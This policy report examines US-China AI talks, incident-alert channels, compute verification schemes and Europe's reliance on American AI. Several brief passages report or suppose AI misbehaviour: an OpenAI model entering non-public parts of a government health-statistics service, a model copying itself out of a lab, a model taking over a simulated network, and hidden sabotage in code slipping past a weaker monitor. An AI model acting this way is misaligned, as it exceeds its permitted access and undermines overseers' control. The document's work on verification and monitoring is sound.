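The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for two years. After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, they announced a new dialogue, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said could start within four to eight weeks. It started after about four months, when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September to discuss trade and AI (The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026)). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries'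 trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Because the same officials also negotiate over tariffs and rare earths, either side can easily withhold cooperation on AI to get something unrelated.

Xi made a state visit to Washington a few days later. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results, including the AI dialogue, a further exchange in November and the incident channel. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication. The American text is almost the same but calls AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)).

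On 10 November Bessent said the coming dialogue in Shenzhen would cover testing methods and a direct alert channel (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later the governments had still not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November during a summit of Pacific economies. In the official Chinese account, Xi asked for closer coordination on AI security risks and Trump for cooperation on super intelligence. The account does not mention the dialogue or the channel (Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). On 24 November a photo caption in the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the next round as set for that month (Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*).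 The two governments don't seem to have published any result from a separate round. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the November exchange.

The one new claim from Shenzhen came from Bessent, who told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview he said that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, which is a much stricter rule. A missile-defence system that fires within seconds would probably break the stricter rule but might satisfy the looser one. In the Chinese account, Xi said only that AI should always remain under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026)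 notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The leaders' next chance to do so is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

A wider agreement looks unlikely for now. Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the Shenzhen summit (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)), while China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing it (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

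### What each side must trust the other to report

Before the September agreement, American officials had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Such a system would depend on many things, as an incident in Australia shows. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a government service that holds health-insurance statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

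If the computers had belonged to a Chinese ministry, OpenAI would have had to notice the intrusion and tell the US government, which would have had to decide to tell Beijing. Beijing would have had to believe that it was an accident. American officials can't pass on what a company hasn't told them, so each government would be relying on the other country's companies as well as its officials.

Deciding whether to believe a report may be the hardest part. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing warns that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. The channel is meant to prevent this, but an attacker could also use it to pass off an attack as an accident. For example, Chinese officials might detect ten intrusions by American AI agents in a year, of which eight are accidents and two are spying operations. If Washington calls all ten accidents, its reports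 don't help Beijing identify the two spying operations. A warning is more convincing if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, because a government is unlikely to reveal its own secret operation. Logs of what the model did would also help, but they might reveal how the developer trains it.

Each side must also trust the other to report dangerous incidents. The Soviet Union did not announce the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 until two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. A model that copied itself out of a Chinese laboratory might leave no such trace in the United States. Sending a warning is also risky. If a government reports that a model has found a flaw in widely used software, the recipient could exploit the flaw before anyone repairs it.

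A clear definition of what to report would reduce some of these problems. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could start a war. For AI, the governments might start with an event that is as easy to define as a detonation, such as a model gaining access to a computer in the other country without permission. Otherwise officials will have to decide under pressure whether an event is serious enough to report, and they will usually have reasons to wait.

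A crisis channel also needs someone to answer it. In February 2023, after American fighters shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency, and the balloon episode supports their argument. Regular test messages between named technical staff would probably help the channel more than another statement by the two leaders.

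### Which kinds of cooperation are safer

Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas in which rivals might cooperate on AI safety. For each, they considered whether the work could advance dangerous AI in general, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give someone an opportunity to do harm.

| Area | Joint work | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Research on ways to confirm claims about AI systems | Inspectors may learn how chips and data centres are secured, and a partner may plant a backdoor |
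| Protocols | Written procedures, such as standards for reporting incidents | A state may shape the standard to favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Shared computing and software tools | A partner may misuse or tamper with them |
| Evaluations | Tests of what models can do | The tests may reveal what a country knows about weapons or its own weak points |

They rank verification and protocols as less challenging. Verification usually confirms something the owner has already declared. If a developer says it trained a model on a particular collection of text, an inspector might check that claim without learning anything else about the model. Discovering the training data without such a declaration is more intrusive. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Evaluations are harder because testing whether a model can help someone attack a power grid may require detailed knowledge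 of that grid.

The ranking covers only risks, so it doesn't show where cooperation would do the most good. It is also based on the judgement of researchers, many of whom work on international AI governance, rather than on an experiment. Research on verification is safer than verification itself, because people can study a monitoring device in a university but must install it in a working data centre to use it for verification.

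Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods falls partly into one of the harder areas. Officials could limit the danger by comparing procedures, such as how many attempts they allow a model or whether they switch its filters off, without revealing sensitive test questions, such as those about nerve agents. The incident channel fits the safer category, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest a common definition of an AI incident as one of the protocols that countries could write together.

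If the US and China built a verification tool together, a backdoor that let one side fake compliance would be especially dangerous, because the other side might stop looking for evidence elsewhere. Publishing the code would help, but the finished device could still differ from the published design. The two countries would also need something like the random selection that protected nuclear inspection equipment.

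### Re-running a sample of the work

Suppose the two countries agree that neither will train a model beyond a certain size until outsiders have tested the previous one. Each would want to know that the other's big data centres were doing only the work they had declared. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) set out an early version of the most developed idea, which is to keep a record of the computing and repeat parts of it later. With a data centre that both sides trust, the check could work like this:

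1. Before a training run, the host country fixes the program, the training data and the model's starting weights. It gives the inspectors a fingerprint of each, a short code calculated from the file. Changing the file changes the code, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it.
2. During the run, the host saves the state of the model at each step, and the inspectors immediately receive a fingerprint of every saved record. The host keeps the records themselves.
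3. After the run, the inspectors pick some steps at random.
4. The host takes the records of those steps to a small data centre that both sides have examined and that has no outside connection.
5. The computers there compare the records with the fingerprints, repeat the steps, and compare the results with what the host recorded.
6. The inspectors learn only whether each step matched, as with the information barriers in nuclear inspection. Staff then erase or destroy the memory.

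The host can't invent a false record after the run because the inspectors already have its fingerprint. It also can't prepare only the steps that the inspectors will choose. If a fraction *f* of the steps are false and the inspectors repeat *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

A training run that lasts 90 days on 100,000 chips, with one step every ten seconds, has 777,600 steps. If the host uses 1 percent of them for a secret project and inspectors repeat 300 chosen at random, they have a 95 percent chance of catching it (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A trusted data centre with 1,000 similar chips would need about 1,000 seconds to repeat each step, or three and a half days for all 300. If the host cheats on only 0.1 percent of the steps, the chance of catching it falls to 26 percent, but the host gains only about two hours of computing.

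These figures depend on an honest repetition giving the same answer, which often doesn't happen on AI chips. Chips round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A large training run involves an enormous number of additions, and their order can vary between runs. Inspectors must either force the chips to work in a fixed order, which slows them down, or accept small differences, which a host might use to hide something.

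Re-running declared work can reveal false statements about it, but not work the host never declared. The host could do extra work between the recorded steps, so inspectors need to check that the declared steps account for all the chips' time. It could also train the forbidden model at a secret site. A site with 100,000 chips would draw well over 100 megawatts, which would be hard to hide from satellites, but ten smaller sites might escape notice.

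### Who supplies the trusted chips

The small data centre reduces the problem of trust but doesn't remove it, because somebody still has to make its processors. The inspectors fear that the processors will report a match when there is none. They could repeat each step on both American and Chinese chips, which would agree on a false result only if both were rigged in the same way. But this would make the rounding problem worse, because different chip designs add numbers in different orders.

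The host fears that a copy of its model will remain on the machines. Using two kinds of chip increases this risk, because either could contain hidden storage. The best protection is to put the building that houses the machines on the host's territory and let no equipment leave. This also gives the host more opportunity to tamper with the equipment, so the inspectors would need seals, cameras and the right to bring some of the parts themselves. Both sides could closely guard a thousand chips and destroy them afterwards, but doing this with 100,000 would be far too expensive.

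Such a building could also run safety tests. The developer would supply its model and the inspectors would supply their questions, without either side seeing the other's material. This would partly address the objection to joint evaluations, because an American test about biological weapons could stay secret from the Chinese developer whose model had to pass it.

Current US and Chinese policies would hinder equipping a trusted data centre in China with American chips. Washington would have to license the chips, and Beijing, which has been keeping most of its companies' H200s out of the mainland, would have to let the chips in.

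### Layers of checks and guarantees on the chip

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, July 2025) proposes six layers of checks so that an agreement doesn't depend on a single device. One layer is security features built into AI chips. Two use separate monitoring equipment, such as devices that record network traffic and sensors that measure physical signs like power use. The other three rely on people, through measures such as whistleblower programmes and staff interviews.

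Several layers are harder to cheat than one because a secret project has to get past all of them. If it had a 50 percent chance of getting past each of three independent layers, it would get past all three only 12.5 percent of the time. Baker and colleagues describe their layers as largely independent, and the human layers do fail for different reasons from the technical ones. For example, an engineer can report a hidden data centre that has no sensors. The technical layers are less independent of one another because they may share suppliers and types of cryptography. The human layers would probably work less well in China, where someone who reported a secret government project to foreigners would risk prison or worse.

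Other researchers, including James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues (2025), want chips to enforce rules as well as record what happens, an approach they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. They would put a secure processor next to the AI chip, inside a casing that detects tampering. The processor would check the instructions and data going to the chip and could stop the chip from doing forbidden work, such as joining a training run above an agreed size.

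A chip that enforces the rules could prevent a violation that a separate recording device would only reveal afterwards. But such a chip is very close to what China's internet regulator accused Nvidia of putting in the H20. The two governments could require that both sign any change to the rules, so that neither could use the chip on its own to shut down the other's data centres. Beijing would still have to believe that the chip had no hidden second way to accept commands. The recording device is easier to accept because someone can unplug it, though that would set off an alarm.

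### What exists and how long the rest would take

Some of the components for such checks are already on sale. Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre chips can sign a statement about the software that controls them, so that a remote customer can check that nobody has altered it. Nvidia designed this to protect customers from a dishonest cloud company, and it is weaker against a determined owner with physical access to the chip. In October 2025, *TEE.fail* showed that equipment costing less than $1,000, far less than a government could spend, could extract secret keys from servers with Intel and AMD processors, and that this also undermined Nvidia's signed statements.

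The complete systems are still proposals. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the technologies they describe have yet to be built or tested against serious attacks, and neither Washington nor Beijing has announced that it will use any of them. Separate monitoring devices would probably come first, because engineers could attach them to existing data centres. A new chip feature usually takes two or three years to go from design to large-scale production, and then it has to spread. If the world's AI computing power doubles every year, a feature in every new chip would cover half of the total after one year and seven-eighths after three. Nearly complete coverage would therefore take at least five years, and Huawei's chips would need the feature too.

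Nuclear history suggests that political will can speed up verification when the equipment already exists. The American and Soviet governments measured each other's nuclear explosions within nine months of agreeing to do so, using an existing method. The Trilateral Initiative, however, had to design much of its equipment and had inspected nothing after six years. An AI agreement would be more like the Trilateral Initiative.

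Events in 2026 have made parts of verification harder. In AISI's December tests, GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-secured simulated company network in every run, so designers of monitoring devices must now expect persistent attacks by AI. The cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced on 5 December also raise concerns about verification schemes that rely on digital fingerprints and signatures, and Chinese officials may not want to depend on the newer American standards. But the same models could speed up the work by searching device designs for flaws before anyone builds them, and each government could run its own model on the shared designs.

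### Arguments over the talks

Supporters think the talks can reduce shared dangers and give each government some insight into the other. American officials could learn which Chinese ministry would handle a runaway model and what Chinese experts fear most. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hold back even those. Xiao, who makes a similar proposal from the Chinese side, considers a sweeping framework unrealistic and would start with narrow topics, such as terminology and exercises that each country could run in parallel.

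Critics worry that China will use the talks to delay American restrictions or to collect secrets. There is little evidence of delay so far. The Commerce Department announced its rule on rented chips three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and the rule took effect on the day of the meeting. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named the new chip curbs among the things that could strain relations afterwards, which suggests that the controls are a greater threat to the talks than the reverse. The fear of espionage is more reasonable, but the risk depends on the subject. A spy could learn a lot from visiting a data centre but almost nothing from a shared definition of an incident.

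A third worry is that the talks will lead to an exchange of "chips for safety", in which Washington sells China better chips in return for promises about AI safety. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington research organisation, reject this exchange. The main problem is that the chips would keep working for years after China broke a promise, and nobody can yet check most of the promises it might make. Rewarding safety measures with chips would also give Beijing a reason to hold back measures that it would otherwise take for its own protection. And Beijing, which is already limiting imports of the H200, may not promise much in return for the chips now on offer.

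The United States also wants to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists, which Bessent described in May as the aim of the talks. Pursued seriously, that aim would mean limits on publishing the weights of strong models. Such limits could take a commercial advantage away from China, whose companies publish these weights more than American ones do. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai warns against using AI security as "an all-purpose justification" for restrictions on open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange. DeepSeek's new conditions for releasing its strongest weights suggest that the two countries' interests overlap more than this dispute implies. Gilad Abiri proposes that the talks next address what developers must do before a release, and both sides now have practices to compare.

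Chinese officials have argued since Geneva that American export controls damage the trust that cooperation needs. Cai adds that both countries may become less secure the harder each seeks security through a technological lead. She would accept exchanges on incidents and testing, but says China won't submit to frameworks that the US alone defines. Bessent, by contrast, told CNBC that America's lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using.

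The Chinese argument is partly self-serving, because Beijing would want the chips whether or not it planned to cooperate, and it agreed to the dialogue in September despite the controls. But the controls do make verification harder in practice. Any agreement would have to cover chips from Huawei, which has been on the American trade blacklist since 2019. American engineers would need Huawei's help to design monitoring devices for those chips, and under present rules they might need a US government licence to help Huawei in return.

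## Ways to reduce the dependence and what they cost

The United States and China can each threaten to withhold something the other needs. Most other countries rely on one or both of them for AI and have less to bargain with. To reduce that dependence, they can build their own capacity, find a second supplier, negotiate guaranteed access, use tools that nobody can withdraw, or keep control of something the supplier needs. The EU has proposed a programme with investment targets totalling €422 billion, but its law on cloud services is unlikely to pass before late 2027. Testing bodies can protect their tools and data sooner and for far less money, but securing access to unreleased models is much harder.

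### Europe's own chips and cloud

The European Commission presented its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June 2026, nine days before the US order against Anthropic. The package contains two proposed laws, the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act, along with strategies for open-source software and energy.

Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) breaks the €422 billion down into €120 billion for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centres, €100 billion for cloud services and AI computing centres, and €2 billion for open-source software. The Commission expects most of the data-centre money to come from private companies, according to The National's *Making our own choices* (2026). The total is therefore more an estimate of what the plan needs than a budget.

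The Chips Act 2.0 would support a European factory for advanced AI chips. A draft put the cost at about €30 billion (Agence Europe, *€320 billion needed over 10 years to strengthen EU's autonomy*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, credits the 2022 Chips Act with €52 billion of investment (Virkkunen and Jørgensen, *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen and Commissioner Jørgensen*). But Blancato notes that Europe's share of chip manufacturing has stayed at 8 to 10 percent since the 1990s, and expects the new act to raise it only modestly (*EU Tech Sovereignty Package*, 2026). Some of the factories from the first act may not be producing yet, so it is too early to conclude that the investment failed.

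The Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to at least triple Europe's data-centre capacity by 2035. It would also sort cloud services for public bodies into four levels, each with stricter rules than the one below on where data is stored and who controls the supplier. The shares in this table are estimates from the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026).

| Level | Who could qualify | Share of public-sector uses |
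|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large American cloud companies that keep the data in Europe | 70% |
| 2 | Joint ventures that run American software under majority European ownership, and others that can show they are free of foreign interference | 20% |
| 3 | Companies under European control, plus any exceptions the Commission grants | 9% |
| 4 | Companies under European control that also fully control their software supply chain | 1% |

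Critics say only about a tenth of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard (level 3 or 4). The Commission's figures count uses, such as a water company's payroll or its early-warning system, so the share of contracts or spending could be quite different. The figures are also rough, because officials based them on talks with three public authorities and on the experience of a similar French scheme.

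A tenth may be enough. A water company, for example, would suffer little if an American court obtained its holiday schedule. But a body that tests AI models would have a good case for level 3 or 4, at least for the machines that hold its secret test questions.

Other criticisms concern how the rules would work. CISPE's *Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy* (2026), from an association of European cloud companies, objects that public bodies would not have to check whether a European service exists. It also warns that a European reseller could get a foreign-controlled service approved at a high level. CISPE's members would profit from stricter rules, but lawmakers can check the claim about resellers against the text. Irion and Warso (2026) conclude in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that the act is "more likely to preserve the status quo" than to help an open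 European alternative grow.

Blancato adds that the Commission left out a "Buy European" rule to avoid American retaliation. Europe's dependence has therefore already weakened the law meant to reduce it.

Levels 3 and 4 would protect a public body mainly against denial and watching. Virkkunen said American companies would find level 3 very difficult to reach because of the CLOUD Act, which lets American investigators demand data held abroad (Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*). The levels give less protection against tampering, because the chips and much of the software would still come from other countries. They also cover only the computers, not the AI models that run on them.

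The Commission estimates that moving to a sovereign cloud would cost a national agency between €7.3 million and €8.6 million over five years, or about €1.6 million a year. A testing body of that size could probably afford this. The Commission also expects governments to save between €21 billion and €61 billion over ten years, much of it from joint purchasing. But governments could also save by buying jointly from American companies, so these savings are a weak argument for sovereignty.

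The Commission wants European providers to raise their share of the European cloud market from about 15 percent to 30 percent by 2035. According to Agence Europe, the most optimistic scenario reaches only 17 percent. That scenario probably describes the market without the new law, but doubling the share still looks ambitious if the law reserves only a tenth of public-sector uses for European-controlled companies. The EU aims to adopt the law in late 2027, according to Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026).

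### A second supplier

A second supplier protects against denial. Most people who lost Claude Fable 5 in June could switch to another American model the same evening, because the order applied to only one company. Suppose that each supplier has a 10 percent chance each year of a cut-off that affects it alone, and that there is a separate 3 percent chance that Washington cuts off foreign access to every American model. The chance that a foreign customer loses all its models at some point in the year is then roughly:

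- 12.7 percent with one American supplier (1 − 0.9 × 0.97)
- 4 percent with two American suppliers (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.1 × 0.1)
- 1.3 percent with one American and one European supplier (0.127 × 0.1)

These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that cut-offs in the same year overlap. But they show that a second American supplier removes most of the risk from a dispute with one company and none of the risk from a general ban.

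Switching to a European supplier would currently mean using a weaker model. Just before the June order, Grimm wrote in the essay *Getting frontier access* that the French company Mistral's Medium 3.5 performs worse than OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 nano and costs 14 times as much.

The weaker model's shortfall matters less if the model is a spare rather than a replacement. Suppose a government security team finds 100 software flaws a week with the best American model and would find 60 with a European one. If it used the European model all year, it would miss 40 × 52 = 2,080 flaws. If it used the American model and kept the European one ready, it would miss 3 × 40 = 120 during a three-week cut-off, about as long as Fable's. Without a spare, it would miss 300.

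The weaker model is therefore much more useful as a backup. But someone has to pay to develop a model that few customers use in normal times, which is an argument for a public subsidy. Governments that accept the security risks could download a Chinese model as a cheaper backup.

A testing body can use a spare model to replace the one that grades answers or helps write tests, but not the one being tested, because testing Mistral's model, for example, would not show how Claude behaves.

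### A shared pool among middle powers

Middle powers, meaning countries with significant technology or money but no complete AI supply chain, could share the cost of building an alternative. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists Japan and South Korea as strong in computer hardware, France and Canada in AI models, and Britain in models and applications. Together they cover much of the supply chain, but none has a model that matches the best American ones.

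Since 2018, the EU and participating countries have jointly bought supercomputers, including JUPITER in Germany, through a body called EuroHPC. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would add a "EuroCloud Federation", through which public bodies could voluntarily share data centres and cloud capacity (Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*). The Commission estimates that setting it up would cost between €170 million and €260 million. A testing body that lost its American cloud account could then borrow another government's machines, if those machines had suitable chips and were free.

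The main weakness of a pool is that its members may abandon one another under pressure. In June, Britain asked Washington to exempt it, while the EU reportedly lobbied separately. A supplier could split a pool by offering one member early access. The members would therefore need to agree in advance who gets computing time in a shortage and whether any of them may accept a separate deal.

### Guaranteed access and why a security order overrides it

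A customer can try to get a binding promise of access. For AISI, the most useful promise would be about timing, such as receiving each new model on the same day as American testers. A contract like this would help if the developer later became less cooperative. It could also bar the developer from supplying a weakened version of the model or limiting the publication of results.

A contract guaranteeing access to a model would do little against the US government, which isn't a party to it. The contract would be no defence for a company that broke export law, and wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. American contract law also generally excuses a company that can't deliver because of a government order, so the customer might not get compensation. The two sides could write compensation into the contract, but that would not restore the customer's access to the model.

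A treaty is stronger because the government itself makes the promise. But trade treaties usually contain a security exception. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, for example, allows a country to take certain actions that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security. Congress can also pass a law that conflicts with an earlier treaty, and American courts would then apply the law.

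A treaty could still require notice. If the United States had to give ten weeks' warning, a testing body that needs ten weeks to change cloud providers could move before it lost anything. Washington would probably insist on an exception for emergencies, and it described the June order as an emergency. But breaking a treaty would at least do it more political damage than sending a letter to one company. Britain's renewed access in October appears to depend only on a change of policy.

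Grimm proposes that national AI security institutes negotiate to keep copies of American models in Europe, on government computers with no outside connection. He compares the arrangement to Trident, Britain's nuclear missile system. Britain controls the weapons but relies on the United States to maintain the missiles. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) objects that hosting data and computing in France might give the government leverage in negotiations but would not prevent a cut-off of American services.

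The disagreement is partly about who operates the machines. Tanner and colleagues describe a partnership in the United Arab Emirates in which the local company G42 owns the infrastructure, while Microsoft runs it and controls many security decisions. Microsoft could obey an American order to stop the service, so hosting the infrastructure locally gives the Emirates little protection. By contrast, evidence in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic indicated that the company can't switch off the Pentagon's version of Claude or see what users ask it. A European government with a similar copy could keep using it after an American order to cut off service, and could keep its questions private.

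Developers have good reason to resist handing over copies of their model weights, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without paying. They might agree only if special hardware kept the weights encrypted. If that hardware needed a new key from the developer every month, the developer could cut off the model by withholding the key. Sending weights abroad is also much more clearly an export than answering questions over the internet, so the US government could require a licence for each new version.

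A local copy would also go out of date quickly. Grimm would accept updates that arrive a couple of weeks after release, but during a dispute they might not arrive at all. The Trident Commission, a cross-party British inquiry, estimated in 2014 that Britain's nuclear force would probably last months rather than years if the United States ended all cooperation. A local copy could help with pre-release testing only if the developer delivered it before release.

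### Inspect and other open tools

AISI published Inspect, its software for testing AI models, in May 2024 under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. A test in Inspect has three main parts: a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow, and a method for scoring the results. Testers can run the same test on a different model by changing one setting, which makes it easier to switch suppliers.

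AISI maintains Inspect with Meridian Labs, an organisation that builds open-source testing tools, and with outside contributors. METR has moved from its own software to Inspect, and Anthropic built its testing tool Petri on it. If Britain closed AISI, these users could keep running their copies. They would have to fix faults and keep up with changes to developers' systems themselves, which would take a few engineers and cost far less than a cloud or chip programme.

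Open code can still become temporarily hard to get. The main copy of Inspect is on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. In 2019 GitHub restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea because of American sanctions. A testing body can easily avoid this problem by keeping its own copy of Inspect and the software it depends on.

Publishing the code also makes tampering easier to find but doesn't prevent it. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used open-source compression tool. The attacker had spent about two years earning the trust of the project's maintainer. A testing body should therefore review updates before installing them.

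Inspect sends questions to a model and scores the answers, so testers can use it only while the model's developer gives them access. AISI wrote Inspect, but that did not help it test Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic withheld the model in September. Each testing body also has to write some of its own questions and keep them secret.

### Keeping something the supplier needs

Lithography is the best-known example of deliberate mutual dependence outside the United States and China. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and it also services them. If the United States cut off Dutch access to AI models, the Netherlands could in theory stop exporting machines or spare parts that American chip factories need.

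The threat is much less useful in practice. Some of ASML's critical parts come from the United States, including light sources made in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate by withholding them. Installed machines would probably keep running for months. A Dutch embargo would also harm Taiwan and eventually reduce Europe's own supply of chips. Few would believe that the Netherlands would risk all this to get a testing body early access to one model.

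So far the Netherlands has mostly used its position in line with American policy, and it has never allowed ASML to ship its most advanced machines to China. China is the better example of successful leverage, since its rare earth controls helped persuade the United States to suspend some trade restrictions in 2025. But China was willing to disrupt foreign factories and could expect the shortage to affect the United States within weeks.

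The EU also has the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since December 2023 that allows it to restrict trade with a country that uses economic pressure to change European policy. The law would have been difficult to use in June because Washington had not demanded anything from Europe in return for access.

ICLE, an American research centre on law and economics, suggests leverage more closely tied to AI. It wants Europe to host enough computing capacity, under European law, to make dependence between allies mutual. American developers that ran much of their business from European data centres would have more to lose in a dispute. But building that much capacity would take years, and Europe would have to welcome the American companies that supporters of autonomy want to rely on less.

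Mutual dependence can discourage a supplier from denying access or attaching conditions, because the customer would notice and could retaliate. It gives much less protection against surveillance or tampering, which the supplier can do in secret. Its main drawback is that both sides stay vulnerable.

### Autonomy or managed interdependence

Supporters of autonomy argue that control over essential technology is part of governing. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, says in its *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026) that Europe "cannot afford to depend on others" for the technology behind its hospitals and energy grids. The French council calls over-reliance on American or Chinese models "a first-order vulnerability" and wants Europe to develop its own frontier models. The council would reserve part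 of Europe's public computing for this work and recruit foreign engineers affected by American restrictions.

Tanner and colleagues reply that complete AI sovereignty is "structurally infeasible for almost any country", because even the United States and China rely on others for some layers. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government maps what it depends on, diversifies its suppliers where it can, and makes its systems easy to move. They acknowledge that contracts may fail under geopolitical stress. ICLE adds that Europe "cannot procure or certify its way to frontier capability" and should treat allies differently from adversaries.

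Both camps have an interest in the outcome. Amazon, Google and Microsoft give money to the Brookings Institution, which published the report by Tanner and colleagues, while European cloud companies would gain from rules that favour them. The report also dates from February 2026, four months before an ally's order cut off its readers' access to two models.

The camps disagree about how much it would cost to catch up. Grimm calculates that if three large European governments together paid Mistral $3 billion a year, that would be only 6 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue. The French council gives no price for its own plan. Chinese developers have stayed within about four to eight months of the American frontier despite limits on their chips, which suggests that following closely costs much less than leading. But American officials and companies accuse some of them of copying American models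 through distillation, and European companies may be unwilling or unable to do the same.

Barczentewicz (2026), in *Build AI, Don't Block Access*, says the gap between frontier systems and the next best is widening. CAISI's estimates for Chinese models don't show this, since they place a model released in June slightly closer to the frontier than one released in April. But two models are weak evidence, and Europe's models may be falling further behind even if China's are not.

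They also disagree about how likely another cut-off is. The French council says the threat is no longer hypothetical, and the White House's September request to withhold new models from AISI supports that view. But Washington reversed both that request and the June order within about three weeks. The council itself thinks a long or large-scale cut-off of ordinary cloud and office software is unlikely.

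The record so far therefore points to short interruptions in access to the newest models, which a backup supplier can cover fairly cheaply. Governments planning chip factories have to consider the risk over a longer period. If the chance of a long cut-off is 2 percent a year, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 18 percent (1 − 0.98¹⁰). A risk of that size could justify considerable spending on domestic capacity, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the yearly risk.

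Grimm illustrates the harm a lagging model can do by imagining a government that defends a server with the two-year-old GPT-4o against an attacker who has Mythos. The French council, however, says the most advanced models don't necessarily bring large productivity gains yet. Both could be right, because they have different work in mind. An office that drafts letters may hardly notice that its model is a year old, but a few months can matter a great deal in cyber defence, as the rapid improvement on AISI's hardest test network showed.

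An old model is good enough for some AI safety testing, such as marking multiple-choice answers. But if a tester uses it to look for sabotage in code written by a much stronger model, it may miss the sabotage and label the code safe.
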